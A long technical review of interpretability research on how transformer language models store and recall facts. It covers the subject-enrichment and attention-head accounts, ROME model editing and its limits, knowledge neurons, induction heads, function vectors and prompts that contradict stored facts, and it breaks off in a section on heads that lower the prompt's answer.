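Suppose that, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", heads attending to "Colosseum" add 2 to the logits of Italy and Rome, and heads attending to "country" add 2 to the logits of Italy and Spain. Italy then gets 4, while Rome and Spain get 2 each, although neither group of heads raises Italy alone. These numbers are invented, but Pythia-2.8b's real rankings look similar. It ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third for this prompt, and France first, Belgium second and Paris third for the Eiffel Tower.

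An attention head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could split each head's direct effect on the answer into a part from the subject and a part from the relation. They called a head a subject head if the subject part was on average more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head if it fell in between.

Subject heads promote attributes whether or not the question asks for them. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads promote many countries or many sports, and mostly the same ones whatever the subject. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the strongest relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. The feed-forward layers at the final position had a direct effect similar to that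 of the relation heads, promoting the whole category without favouring the right answer.

The feed-forward layers thus appear to add attributes of one entity at the subject position and to help narrow the answer to a category at the final position. The finding about the final position covers only direct effects, and Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism contributes to the answer. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, most of them with common words as answers. They also found the three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

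If recall is additive, no single component needs to hold the complete fact. An ablation that turns a right answer into a wrong one may have removed only a small contribution that kept the right answer's score above the others.

### Carrying the country first

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a different order, in which attention heads first carry the country's name to the final position and feed-forward layers there then map it to the name of its capital.

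The main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 225 prompts made from 15 countries and 15 wordings. Under the logit lens, the country's name became noticeable at the final position in layer 9, and the capital overtook it in layer 10. Patching identified one head in layer 9 and one in layer 10. Both attended mainly to the country, and the more they attended to it, the more their output pointed towards the country's own name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

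Lv and colleagues then approximated each feed-forward output as a weighted sum of the outputs of the heads in the same layer, the incoming stream and a constant vector. Of the 12 heads in layer 9, the one that carries the country had the highest weight, at 0.08, and ten had negative weights. The feed-forward layer therefore slightly strengthens the country's name and weakens what most of the other heads added. A deeper feed-forward layer adds a component that moves the stream towards the capital, which the researchers compare to applying a function, get_capital, to the country.

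This would place the association between Poland and Warsaw in feed-forward layers at the final position, not at "Poland". But the evidence does not rule out enrichment. The logit lens shows which token ranks first, and a vector in which Poland ranks first can also contain a good deal of information about Warsaw. The layer 9 head, for example, outputs information about both the country and its capital. Its weights map country vectors to scores that rank the right capitals near the top, and they produce some capitals even from a country's raw embedding.

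The two accounts may also describe different routes in the same network. When Geva and colleagues withheld the enriched subject, extraction fell by at most half, so some of it may use a route that needs only the country's name. The accounts could also differ because the two studies had no models in common. Lv and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, medium and large, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B, most of them smaller than GPT-2 XL. To decide between the two orders, researchers would have to remove the enrichment at the country's name in one of these models, leave the name recognisable, and test whether the late feed-forward layers still produced the capital.

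### Rewriting a fact

If the middle feed-forward layers store a fact, changing their weights should change that fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one association in one layer.

ROME treats the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a linear associative memory. Its "key", k*, is not a single row of the first matrix but the full list of memory coefficients that the layer computes at the subject's last token. The researchers average this list over 50 random short texts that end with the subject. They then search for an output vector v* that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the subject stays recognisable. Finally, they change the matrix to

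W_new = W + (v* − W k*) · (C⁻¹ k*)^T / (k* · C⁻¹ k*)

where C records which coefficients tend to be active together in Wikipedia text. If the new matrix multiplies k*, the fraction becomes 1, the old output cancels and v* remains. For another list of coefficients, k, the output changes by the same correction times

(k · C⁻¹ k*) / (k* · C⁻¹ k*)

which is close to 0 if k has little in common with k*. The edit should therefore affect the Space Needle and leave other landmarks alone.

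Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they collected for the purpose. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also changed every targeted fact, but the true answer remained more likely for only 40.4% of the similar subjects. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model edited with ROME still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy and astrophysics, while models edited with two competing methods described him as a medical scientist.

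Edits worked best at the subject's last token. On paraphrases, they were most effective at layer 18, close to layer 15, where tracing peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that these layers store the facts. But the search for v* only has to find an output of the chosen layer that leads to the new answer, so it would succeed even if the old fact were stored elsewhere, as long as the new vector was strong enough to override it.

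### Knowledge neurons

ROME spreads an association over a whole matrix. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, that a few individual units express each fact. They worked with BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in blanks and can use the text on both sides. Their prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, covered 27,738 facts.

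For each unit in a feed-forward layer, they raised the memory coefficient from 0 to its normal value w in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer. This approximates

score = w · ∫ P′(α w) dα, for α from 0 to 1

They kept units that scored at least a fifth of the maximum for most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 units per fact, mostly in the top layers. Setting their coefficients to zero lowered the answer's probability by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Making the same changes to units chosen only for their high coefficients had almost no effect.

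Part of this result follows from the method. As written, the formula's integral equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when the unit's coefficient is set to zero, so the method selects units whose removal lowers that probability. The number of units is small because the researchers adjusted the threshold for each relation until the average was between two and five. Other results are more informative. Pairs of facts shared 1.23 units on average when they had the same relation, but only 0.09 when they had different relations. On text from the web, the units were much more active when a sentence contained both the subject and the masked answer than when it contained the subject alone.

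*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it found one unit for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural unit also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which usually goes with a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". The unit seems to respond to which words occur together rather than to a rule of grammar. By the measures that Dai and colleagues had used for facts, grammar was about as concentrated as facts were, and in the same top layers. Anyone who takes a small set of influential units as evidence of stored knowledge would therefore have to accept the same evidence for stored knowledge about the word "these".

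The effects were too weak to control the output. Suppressing the units overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices in the grammar tests. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

The two studies that first located facts in feed-forward units or layers also found them in different places. Dai and colleagues looked only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and found units near the top of the network. Meng and colleagues studied GPT-2 and found middle layers at the subject. The results may differ because the two models process text differently, but a unit at the blank may also express an answer supplied by earlier layers and other positions.

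### How far an edit reaches

Niu and colleagues also tested ROME by using it to change the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Causal tracing showed no clear separation between an early effect at the subject and a late effect at the end of the prompt, either for grammatical prompts or for many facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

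The capital test is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME attaches the new answer to the coefficients that "Canada" produces, and "Rome is the capital of" does not contain that word. Meng and colleagues had themselves pointed out that each edit works in one direction. Ordinary training has a similar limit, known as the reversal curse. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. Chughtai and colleagues explain this by the same circuit, in which enrichment at A and a head that reads A can produce B, but nothing runs from B to A.

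One-way recall therefore does not show that the edited association differs from the original ones. It suggests that both kinds are links from a name to an attribute, without the consequences a person would draw from a fact. The toothache case also suggests this, since the new link depended on the word used. Whether such links count as knowledge is partly a matter of definition. For locating them, it matters more whether an edit must change the layer that held the old link in order to work.

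### Editing where the trace is weak

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit works better in layers where the trace of that fact is strong, as it should if editing replaces what is stored in a layer. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly and edited each with ROME at nine different layers.

The strength of a fact's trace at a layer did not predict how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Popular editing methods target layers 4 to 9, but edits also worked on the many facts whose strongest trace was elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

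ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments the layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 points. It helped most clearly, adding about 3 points, when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely resembles tracing.

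Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a new vector from one layer can outweigh what five or ten others have added. Averages over many facts were misleading because edits and traces both tend to do well in the lower and middle layers, even though the trace of a particular fact does not show where to edit it.

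The editing method, ROME, does not depend on feed-forward layers either. Any matrix can count as an associative memory, so *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to three kinds of matrix in Mamba-2.8b, a language model that is not a transformer.

### Differences between model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models further trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1.

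In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered the answer best, as in the original study. In the Qwen models, early attention outputs also had large effects. The DeepSeek models behaved like the models they were built from.

When the researchers severed layers instead, as Meng and colleagues had done, the difference disappeared. The table gives the share of the recovered probability lost when they severed the layers with the most concentrated effect.

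| Model | Feed-forward layers severed | Attention layers severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

In a third experiment, Choe and colleagues set the attention or feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token to zero for five layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing the early attention outputs now caused a large drop in this count in most Qwen models and in Llama-3.2-3B, although the Llama model had looked like GPT-2 in the restoration experiment. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues trust this experiment more than the severing test, because information can get around a severed attention layer by other paths, and they conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

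The three results could instead reflect attention's role in identifying the subject. Attention at the last token of a name gathers information about which name it is, for example from the earlier tokens of "Space Needle". A clean attention output would then restore the identity of a corrupted subject, and the feed-forward layers could use it to look up the attributes. In the severing test, the restored vector already contains that identity, so attention has little to add. Deleting early attention outputs from the start would prevent the model from identifying the subject, which would reduce the number of related words. On this reading, the Qwen models rely more on early attention to identify the subject, but the attributes could still come from feed-forward layers.

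Choe and colleagues repeated the restoration experiment with single-token subjects, and the Qwen pattern remained. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because a token also attends to itself, so its attention output can encode which token it is. A more decisive experiment would try to read the attributes from the early attention outputs before any feed-forward layer had processed them.

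The cause of the difference is also unknown. The researchers compared feed-forward width, the number and type of attention heads, the tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these alone separated the two groups. For example, Llama-3.2-1B has the same type of attention as the Qwen models and a similarly large vocabulary, but in these tests it behaved like GPT-2 XL.

### What "stored in the feed-forward layers" can mean

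Saying that a fact is "stored in the feed-forward layers" can mean that recall needs these layers, that changing them is enough to change the fact, or that the association is nowhere else. The experiments support these three claims to very different degrees.

There is good evidence that recall needs the early feed-forward layers. They supplied most of the visible enrichment in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and severing them at the subject caused large losses in all four model families that Choe and colleagues tested, including Qwen. But a layer can be necessary without containing the fact. In the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues, the feed-forward layer was essential for every answer although the embeddings held all the attributes. In GPT-2 XL, few attributes are visible in the embeddings and many appear after the early feed-forward layers, which is evidence that those layers store facts. But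 the ablations removed ten layers at a time, so they do not tie a fact to any single layer.

Editing a single feed-forward layer is also enough to change the answer to a question, and usually the answers to its paraphrases. The same edit works in layers where tracing finds almost no effect, so its success is little evidence of where the original association was stored. An engineer can therefore correct a fact without knowing where it is stored, but an edit meant to remove a fact may leave the original association in the model.

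Attention heads also store associations, at least in the GPT-2 models and GPT-J. Heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J have weights that link subjects to their attributes, and a head in GPT-2 small links countries to capitals. In the Polish example, "Warsaw" can come from feed-forward layers at "Poland", from the heads that read that position, and from feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt. An experiment that disables only one of these sources has not removed the memorised answer.

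## How does a model use the prompt, and when does it need stored associations to do so?

Some prompts contain everything a model needs to continue them. If an invented name appears twice in a text, the model can complete the second mention by copying the first. Other prompts only indicate which stored association to use. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Poland:", the examples show that the task is to name capitals, but the model must retrieve "Warsaw" from its weights.

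### Copying with two attention heads

Copying is the best understood of these abilities. An induction head completes the pattern [A][B] ... [A] with [B], using information that another head has prepared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* uses the opening of the first Harry Potter novel as an example. There, "Dursley" follows the first two occurrences of "Mrs". If "Dursley" were a single token, a model would predict it again after the third "Mrs" in three steps:

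- At "Dursley", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and adds a record of "Mrs" to the residual stream. Researchers call this a previous-token head.
- At the third "Mrs", the induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with the records at all earlier positions. The records at "Dursley" match, so it attends there.
- The induction head copies what it finds, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

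The attention weight w(i, j) of an induction head is high when the token at position i is the same as the token at position j − 1. In this example the prediction is wrong, because the third "Mrs" is followed by "Potter". While induction heads were forming during training, models became worse at predicting this "Potter" and better at completing "Dursleys".

The second head needs the output of the first, so a standard transformer must have at least two layers to copy in this way. It does not need feed-forward layers, since attention-only transformers also form induction heads. Nor does it need a stored association between the two tokens, so researchers test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens.

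To answer "London" to the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the model has to match the question with the earlier statement by meaning. Strict copying would not work. A head that matched only the last token would copy the word that followed that token earlier in the prompt, which is "is" for "Poland" and "What" for the colon.

### The evidence on induction heads

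Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed within a short period. Over the same period, the gap between the models' prediction error on the 50th token and their lower error on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their gap grew little.

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could use the previous token when deciding where to attend. This makes induction possible in a single layer, and one-layer models then improved too. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit the models got from earlier text. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

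Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters that copied random sequences and also matched looser patterns. One attended to the corresponding words in a translated sentence. Another handled invented lists with lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category. They suggest that such heads use the same mechanism on more abstract features, which would let them complete [A][B] after something only similar to A. These examples make it plausible that induction heads have a broader role, but they do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on those heads.

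### Function vectors

A model given the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo" needs some representation of the task before it can do the same for Poland. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small number of attention heads carry such a representation.

They gave models prompts made of input-output pairs and averaged each head's output at the final position over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the outputs among the examples, so that the task was no longer recognisable, and inserted one head's average output into the run. The rise in the probability of the right answer measured how much that head contributed. In GPT-J, the researchers selected the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. The function vector for a task t is the sum of their average outputs:

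v(t) = sum over the selected heads h of mean output(h, t)

The researchers gave the models prompts without examples and added this vector to the residual stream at the final position, about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. On the capitals task alone, GPT-J reached 83.2%. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but with the vector it named Amsterdam.

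The vector for capitals is the same for every country, so it cannot specify which capital belongs to Poland. The model must supply that association. Under the logit lens, the vector's top tokens include Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, so it might only promote capitals in general, while the country's attributes determine which one the model outputs. This would fit Chughtai and colleagues' additive account of recall.

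To test this explanation, Todd and colleagues built artificial vectors with the same 100 top tokens. These reached 58.1% on capitals, with large variation between runs, but only 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original vector. Promoting a category may therefore explain much of the effect for capitals, but almost none for antonyms. Function vectors also had little effect when added in late layers. If they only raised logits directly, they should work there too, so later layers probably have to process them.

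Some function vectors can be combined. For a list of countries, the researchers took the vector for "capital of the first", added "copy the last" and subtracted "copy the first". With the combined vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country in 60% of cases, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples of that task. Selecting an item from the prompt and mapping it to a stored answer can therefore be partly separate operations. The same arithmetic worked poorly for antonyms and translation into French, with accuracies of 7% and 6%.

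### Which heads matter for learning from examples

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations showed that accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads. They also compared these heads with induction heads. In seven of their 12 models, the top 2% of each type had no head in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two abilities were still correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile as induction heads, and in most models induction heads ranked similarly high as function-vector heads.

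This correlation made earlier ablations misleading. Removing the strongest induction heads, without accounting for their overlap with function-vector heads, lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. In models above a billion parameters, this extra loss came mostly from heads that also carry function vectors. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both types mattered about equally, so studies of small models could easily overestimate the role of copying in larger ones.

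Yin and Steinhardt also added function vectors to prompts with shuffled examples. In most models, this restored most of the accuracy lost through shuffling, but it did not in Pythia-2.8b. Todd and colleagues' finding therefore extends to several smaller models. Olsson and colleagues' case for induction heads remains strongest for small models and repeated text.

### From Poland to Warsaw by addition

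Once the task is clear, some component must turn the country into its capital. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced this step in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, using prompts that give Paris as the capital of France and then ask for the capital of Poland. In the 24-layer GPT-2 medium, the logit lens ranked "Poland" first at the final position in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. Most of the models they examined, up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, went through similar stages. Lv and colleagues later found the same order in GPT-2 small.

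In the Polish example, the change came from the feed-forward output of layer 19. Merullo and colleagues replaced the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with that vector on a different prompt, which repeated the words "table mug free China". The model would normally predict another "China", but with the vector it predicted "Beijing". Across all countries, the capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average, and came first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases, the vector had no real effect.

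The saved vector came from a question about Poland, but it also promoted Beijing, so it must contain something more general than the pair Poland and Warsaw. Older word embeddings have a similar property, in that the difference between the vectors for Warsaw and Poland resembles the difference between those for Beijing and China. If a model uses this regularity, the feed-forward output at layer 19 applies a general mapping from countries to capitals, but the link between a particular country and its capital is in the vectors for the two names. Earlier layers could also have added information about the capital to the country's vector. Because the success rate was low, the layers that the researchers overwrote may also contribute something specific to each country.

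*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that such arithmetic works only within the part of the vector space that represents meaning, because a model's vectors also encode other information, such as spelling. This may explain some of the failures. In GPT-J, the intervention worked well for capitalising words but less well for capital cities. Merullo and colleagues also found the mechanism only in one-to-one relations, which excludes facts such as people's birthplaces.

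### Recalled answers and answers in the prompt

Merullo and colleagues then compared prompts that require recall with prompts that contain the answer. When the prompt first stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Poland" was never the top token under the logit lens, and "Warsaw" ranked first from layer 16 onward.

They also removed feed-forward layers, starting from the top of the network. In BLOOM, removing 24 of them reduced accuracy by 73%, to 1%, when the answer was not in the prompt, and by 17% when it was. The pattern was similar in all six models they tested, which suggests that late feed-forward layers matter much more for transforming or recalling an answer than for copying one.

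However, the BLOOM figures come from a task about coloured objects whose two versions differed only in whether the answer should begin with a capital letter. Turning "brown" into "Brown" requires a stored association, but not really a fact about the world. The researchers repeated the test with capital cities, and accuracy on recalled answers again fell much sooner than accuracy on copied ones. But that prompt stated the true capital, so it agreed with the model's memory. The early feed-forward layers also remained in place, and they may help the model recognise that the question and the earlier statement are about the same country. The experiment therefore does not show that a large model can copy without feed-forward layers.

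### One memory read twice

Even inferring the task can require stored facts. To recognise "France: Paris" as a country paired with its capital, a model must have stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) shows how one feed-forward layer can recover the relation from the examples and then use it to find the answer.

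In their construction, every subject, relation and answer has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Each relation pairs every subject with a different answer. The layer has three units for each combination of a subject and an answer. If "capital" is the only relation between France and Paris, their units are:

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| France + capital | Paris |
| France + Paris | capital |
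| Paris + capital | France |

The non-linear function squares the dot product of the input and the key. Suppose the input is the sum of the vectors for Poland and capital. It matches both parts of the key "Poland + capital", so the dot product is 2 and the layer adds 4 times the vector for Warsaw. Tokyo gets a weight of 1 from the key "Japan + capital", and another 1 from the unit for Poland and Tokyo, whose key is just Poland because no relation connects the two. Every wrong answer gets a total weight of 2 in this way, compared with 4 for Warsaw. Without the squaring, Warsaw would also get 2 and would tie with the wrong answers.

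The input France + Paris works in the same way. The relation "capital" gets 4 and every other relation gets 2.

Attention has to prepare these inputs, which is harder with two examples. Suppose there were another relation that paired France with Tokyo and Japan with Paris. If the model attended equally to all four words, with a weight of 0.25 each, both relations would score 0.5. If it gave France and Paris 0.4 each and Japan and Tokyo 0.1 each, the scores would be

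capital: (0.4 + 0.4)² + (0.1 + 0.1)² = 0.68

swapped relation: (0.4 + 0.1)² + (0.1 + 0.4)² = 0.50

The model must therefore treat the words of each example alike, but favour one example over the other. Huang and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer learns this attention pattern in a minimal case with three subjects, and found it in experiments with larger sets of subjects. The pattern also appeared when they trained the feed-forward layer on facts instead of constructing it. Eight training sequences were often enough for the model to identify the relation with high accuracy. The model then outputs the relation as a token, attends to Poland, and uses the same feed-forward layer again to obtain Warsaw.

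This model is very small, and its training data included the relation as an intermediate step. Without that step, its accuracy could not exceed one third. A deeper network might do the second look-up in a later layer without outputting the relation first, but these experiments do not test whether pretrained models do so. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) studies a similar task and gives a construction for factual recall that uses only attention. The task therefore requires stored associations, but not necessarily in feed-forward layers.

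### False examples

Examples can also contradict what a model has learned. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, with the labels consistently swapped. With 40 examples, swapping the labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy against the true labels by 28 percentage points. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the swapped label over the other wrong ones, so it was following the examples and not just making random errors.

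Under the logit lens, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers. In GPT-J, the two accuracies separated between layers 13 and 14 on almost all the datasets. Accuracy then rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. The researchers removed all attention heads or all feed-forward layers in the later part of three models. The table shows accuracy with false examples, averaged over 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

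| Model | Full model | Late attention heads removed | Late feed-forward layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, attention in the late layers clearly spreads the false labels. The effect is smaller in GPT-2 XL and absent in GPT-NeoX, although that model is the largest of the three.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier texts from the same class as the current one. This is a looser form of induction, because the texts need not share any words. They chose five such heads in GPT-J using a toy task about plants, sports and animals. On that task, the heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. Removing them reduced the gap in accuracy between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false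 ones by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, while removing five random heads barely reduced it. Removing the chosen heads also caused little loss of accuracy when the examples were correct.

The model's favoured answer in the middle layers seems to depend on knowing what the labels mean. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", accuracy in those layers was no better than chance. Late heads can therefore override an answer that draws on stored associations. This is not always a mistake, because the user may have swapped the labels on purpose. Function-vector heads also attend mainly to the outputs of examples, and the researchers did not separate them from heads that copy labels, so some of the five heads may carry information about the task as well as copy labels.

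### Examples that contradict each other

A late change of answer doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt is overriding memory. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models sets of examples in which one example followed a different rule from the rest. They used two tasks that models could not solve above chance without examples: inferring an arithmetic operation and learning the meanings of invented words.

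That single example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, and by as much as 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still dropped when seven correct examples accompanied the false one. In the arithmetic task, when the false example changed a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the false rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

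Linear probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers. The logit lens showed clear probabilities for either rule only in late layers, as in the experiments with false labels. Both rules came from the prompt, so late layers appear to resolve conflicts even when stored associations support neither rule.

Jiao and colleagues found heads in the early and middle layers that attended strongly to particular examples and changed their output when those examples were false. They also found late heads that shifted their support towards the false rule. Removing eight of the early and middle-layer heads raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B by a relative 11.1%. In Qwen3-4B, removing heads of either type raised accuracy by less than 2%. These heads therefore explain only part of the failure, and how much they explain depends on the model.

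### Attention and feed-forward layers in combination

Merullo and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers support recall, while attention copies from the prompt. This is a useful approximation, but many predictions need both mechanisms at once. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) examined such cases in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They selected late feed-forward units whose values strongly promote a single token, then looked for earlier attention heads whose outputs matched those units' keys.

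In GPT-2 large, one attention head activated the feed-forward unit for "as" in phrases like "as early as", but not in "such as". Two different heads activated the unit for "number", one in rankings like "number one" and the other in phrases like "passport number". In these cases, attention detects a context and a feed-forward unit supplies the word that usually follows, even if that word has not yet appeared in the prompt.

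Such clear cases may be uncommon. The researchers had GPT-4 describe when each head was active, then use the description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The average score in GPT-2 large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The clear cases still resemble the invented network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", which needs both the attention head and the feed-forward unit to produce the answer.

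## When the prompt contradicts a stored fact, which attention heads tip the answer?

In the Polish example, attention heads have to carry both Warsaw and London to the final position, so measuring what each head contributes there is one way to find out why a model picks one of them. Halawi and colleagues did something similar for prompts with swapped labels and found five late heads in GPT-J that spread the false labels. Other groups have looked for such heads using prompts that state a false fact. They agree that a few heads can strongly influence the answer, but disagree about what those heads do.

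### Word frequency and model size

Yu and colleagues first examined which facts a prompt overrides most easily. The Pythia models' training data is public, so the team could count how often each country and capital appears in its 210 million documents. They then sorted the names into ten groups by frequency.

Pythia-1.4b gave more memorised answers when the country was common, as expected if frequent mentions strengthen an association. It was also more likely to repeat the false capital from the prompt when that capital was rare, such as Palikir, in Micronesia, than when it was common, such as Beijing, regardless of how common the country was. The reason is unclear. A model trained on many mentions of Beijing also associates it strongly with China, which may interfere with the claim that Beijing is the capital of Poland, but the researchers did not test this.

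Larger models gave more memorised answers overall. The increase appeared first for the most common countries and reached rarer ones as the models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The GPT-2 models behaved similarly, although their training data is not public, so the counts are only approximate for them.

### Reversing one head in Pythia-1.4b

To find the heads involved, Yu and colleagues calculated each head's direct effect on the choice between the two capitals. If h is the vector that a head adds at the final position, and u(w) is the output matrix's column for the token w, the effect is

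d = h · u(Warsaw) − h · u(London)

A positive d favours the memorised answer. The researchers computed d for all 384 heads on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the prompt. They selected heads that consistently favoured one type of answer, multiplied each one's output by a factor α, and kept the two with the strongest effect. The "memory head" is 15.7 (layer 15, head 7). The "in-context head" is in layer 19, but the researchers number it inconsistently, as 19.14, 19.12 and 19.4.

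Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 worked best. The head then subtracts 70% of what it would normally add. Before the change, Pythia-1.4b gave the prompt answer for 26% of the 62,992 prompts and the memorised answer for 43%. In most of the other cases, it repeated the name of the country. After the change, it gave the memorised answer 4% of the time and the prompt answer 88% of the time according to the abstract, or 86.2% according to the detailed results. The frequency of the names no longer made a difference.

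Producing more memorised answers was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised their share only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough for this, because the facts are probably stored in feed-forward layers.

Head 15.7 also seems to have a narrow role. On CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the same change made the model give both the memorised answer and the prompt's answer less often, in favour of other answers. The researchers decomposed the head's weights to see which tokens it can promote most strongly, and many were geographical, such as "Italian", "Greek" and "Brazil". A different sample of prompts led them to another head, 11.11, which had a similar effect on the capitals, but the tokens it promotes had no recognisable theme.

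The measure d does not distinguish between raising one answer's logit and lowering the other's, which matters for interpreting these results. A head that adds 3 to the logit of Warsaw and a head that subtracts 3 from the logit of London both have a d of 3, but only the first would be recalling anything.

### Heads that lower the prompt answer

Ortu and colleagues looked at the two logits separately. They took 10,000 facts from CounterFact and built prompts that begin with "Redefine:", state that Google developed the iPhone, and then repeat the sentence up to the missing name. GPT-2 small preferred the prompt answer, Google, in 96% of cases. (One sentence in the paper credits the memorised answer with the 96%, but this is clearly a slip, since all the other results have it at 4%.)

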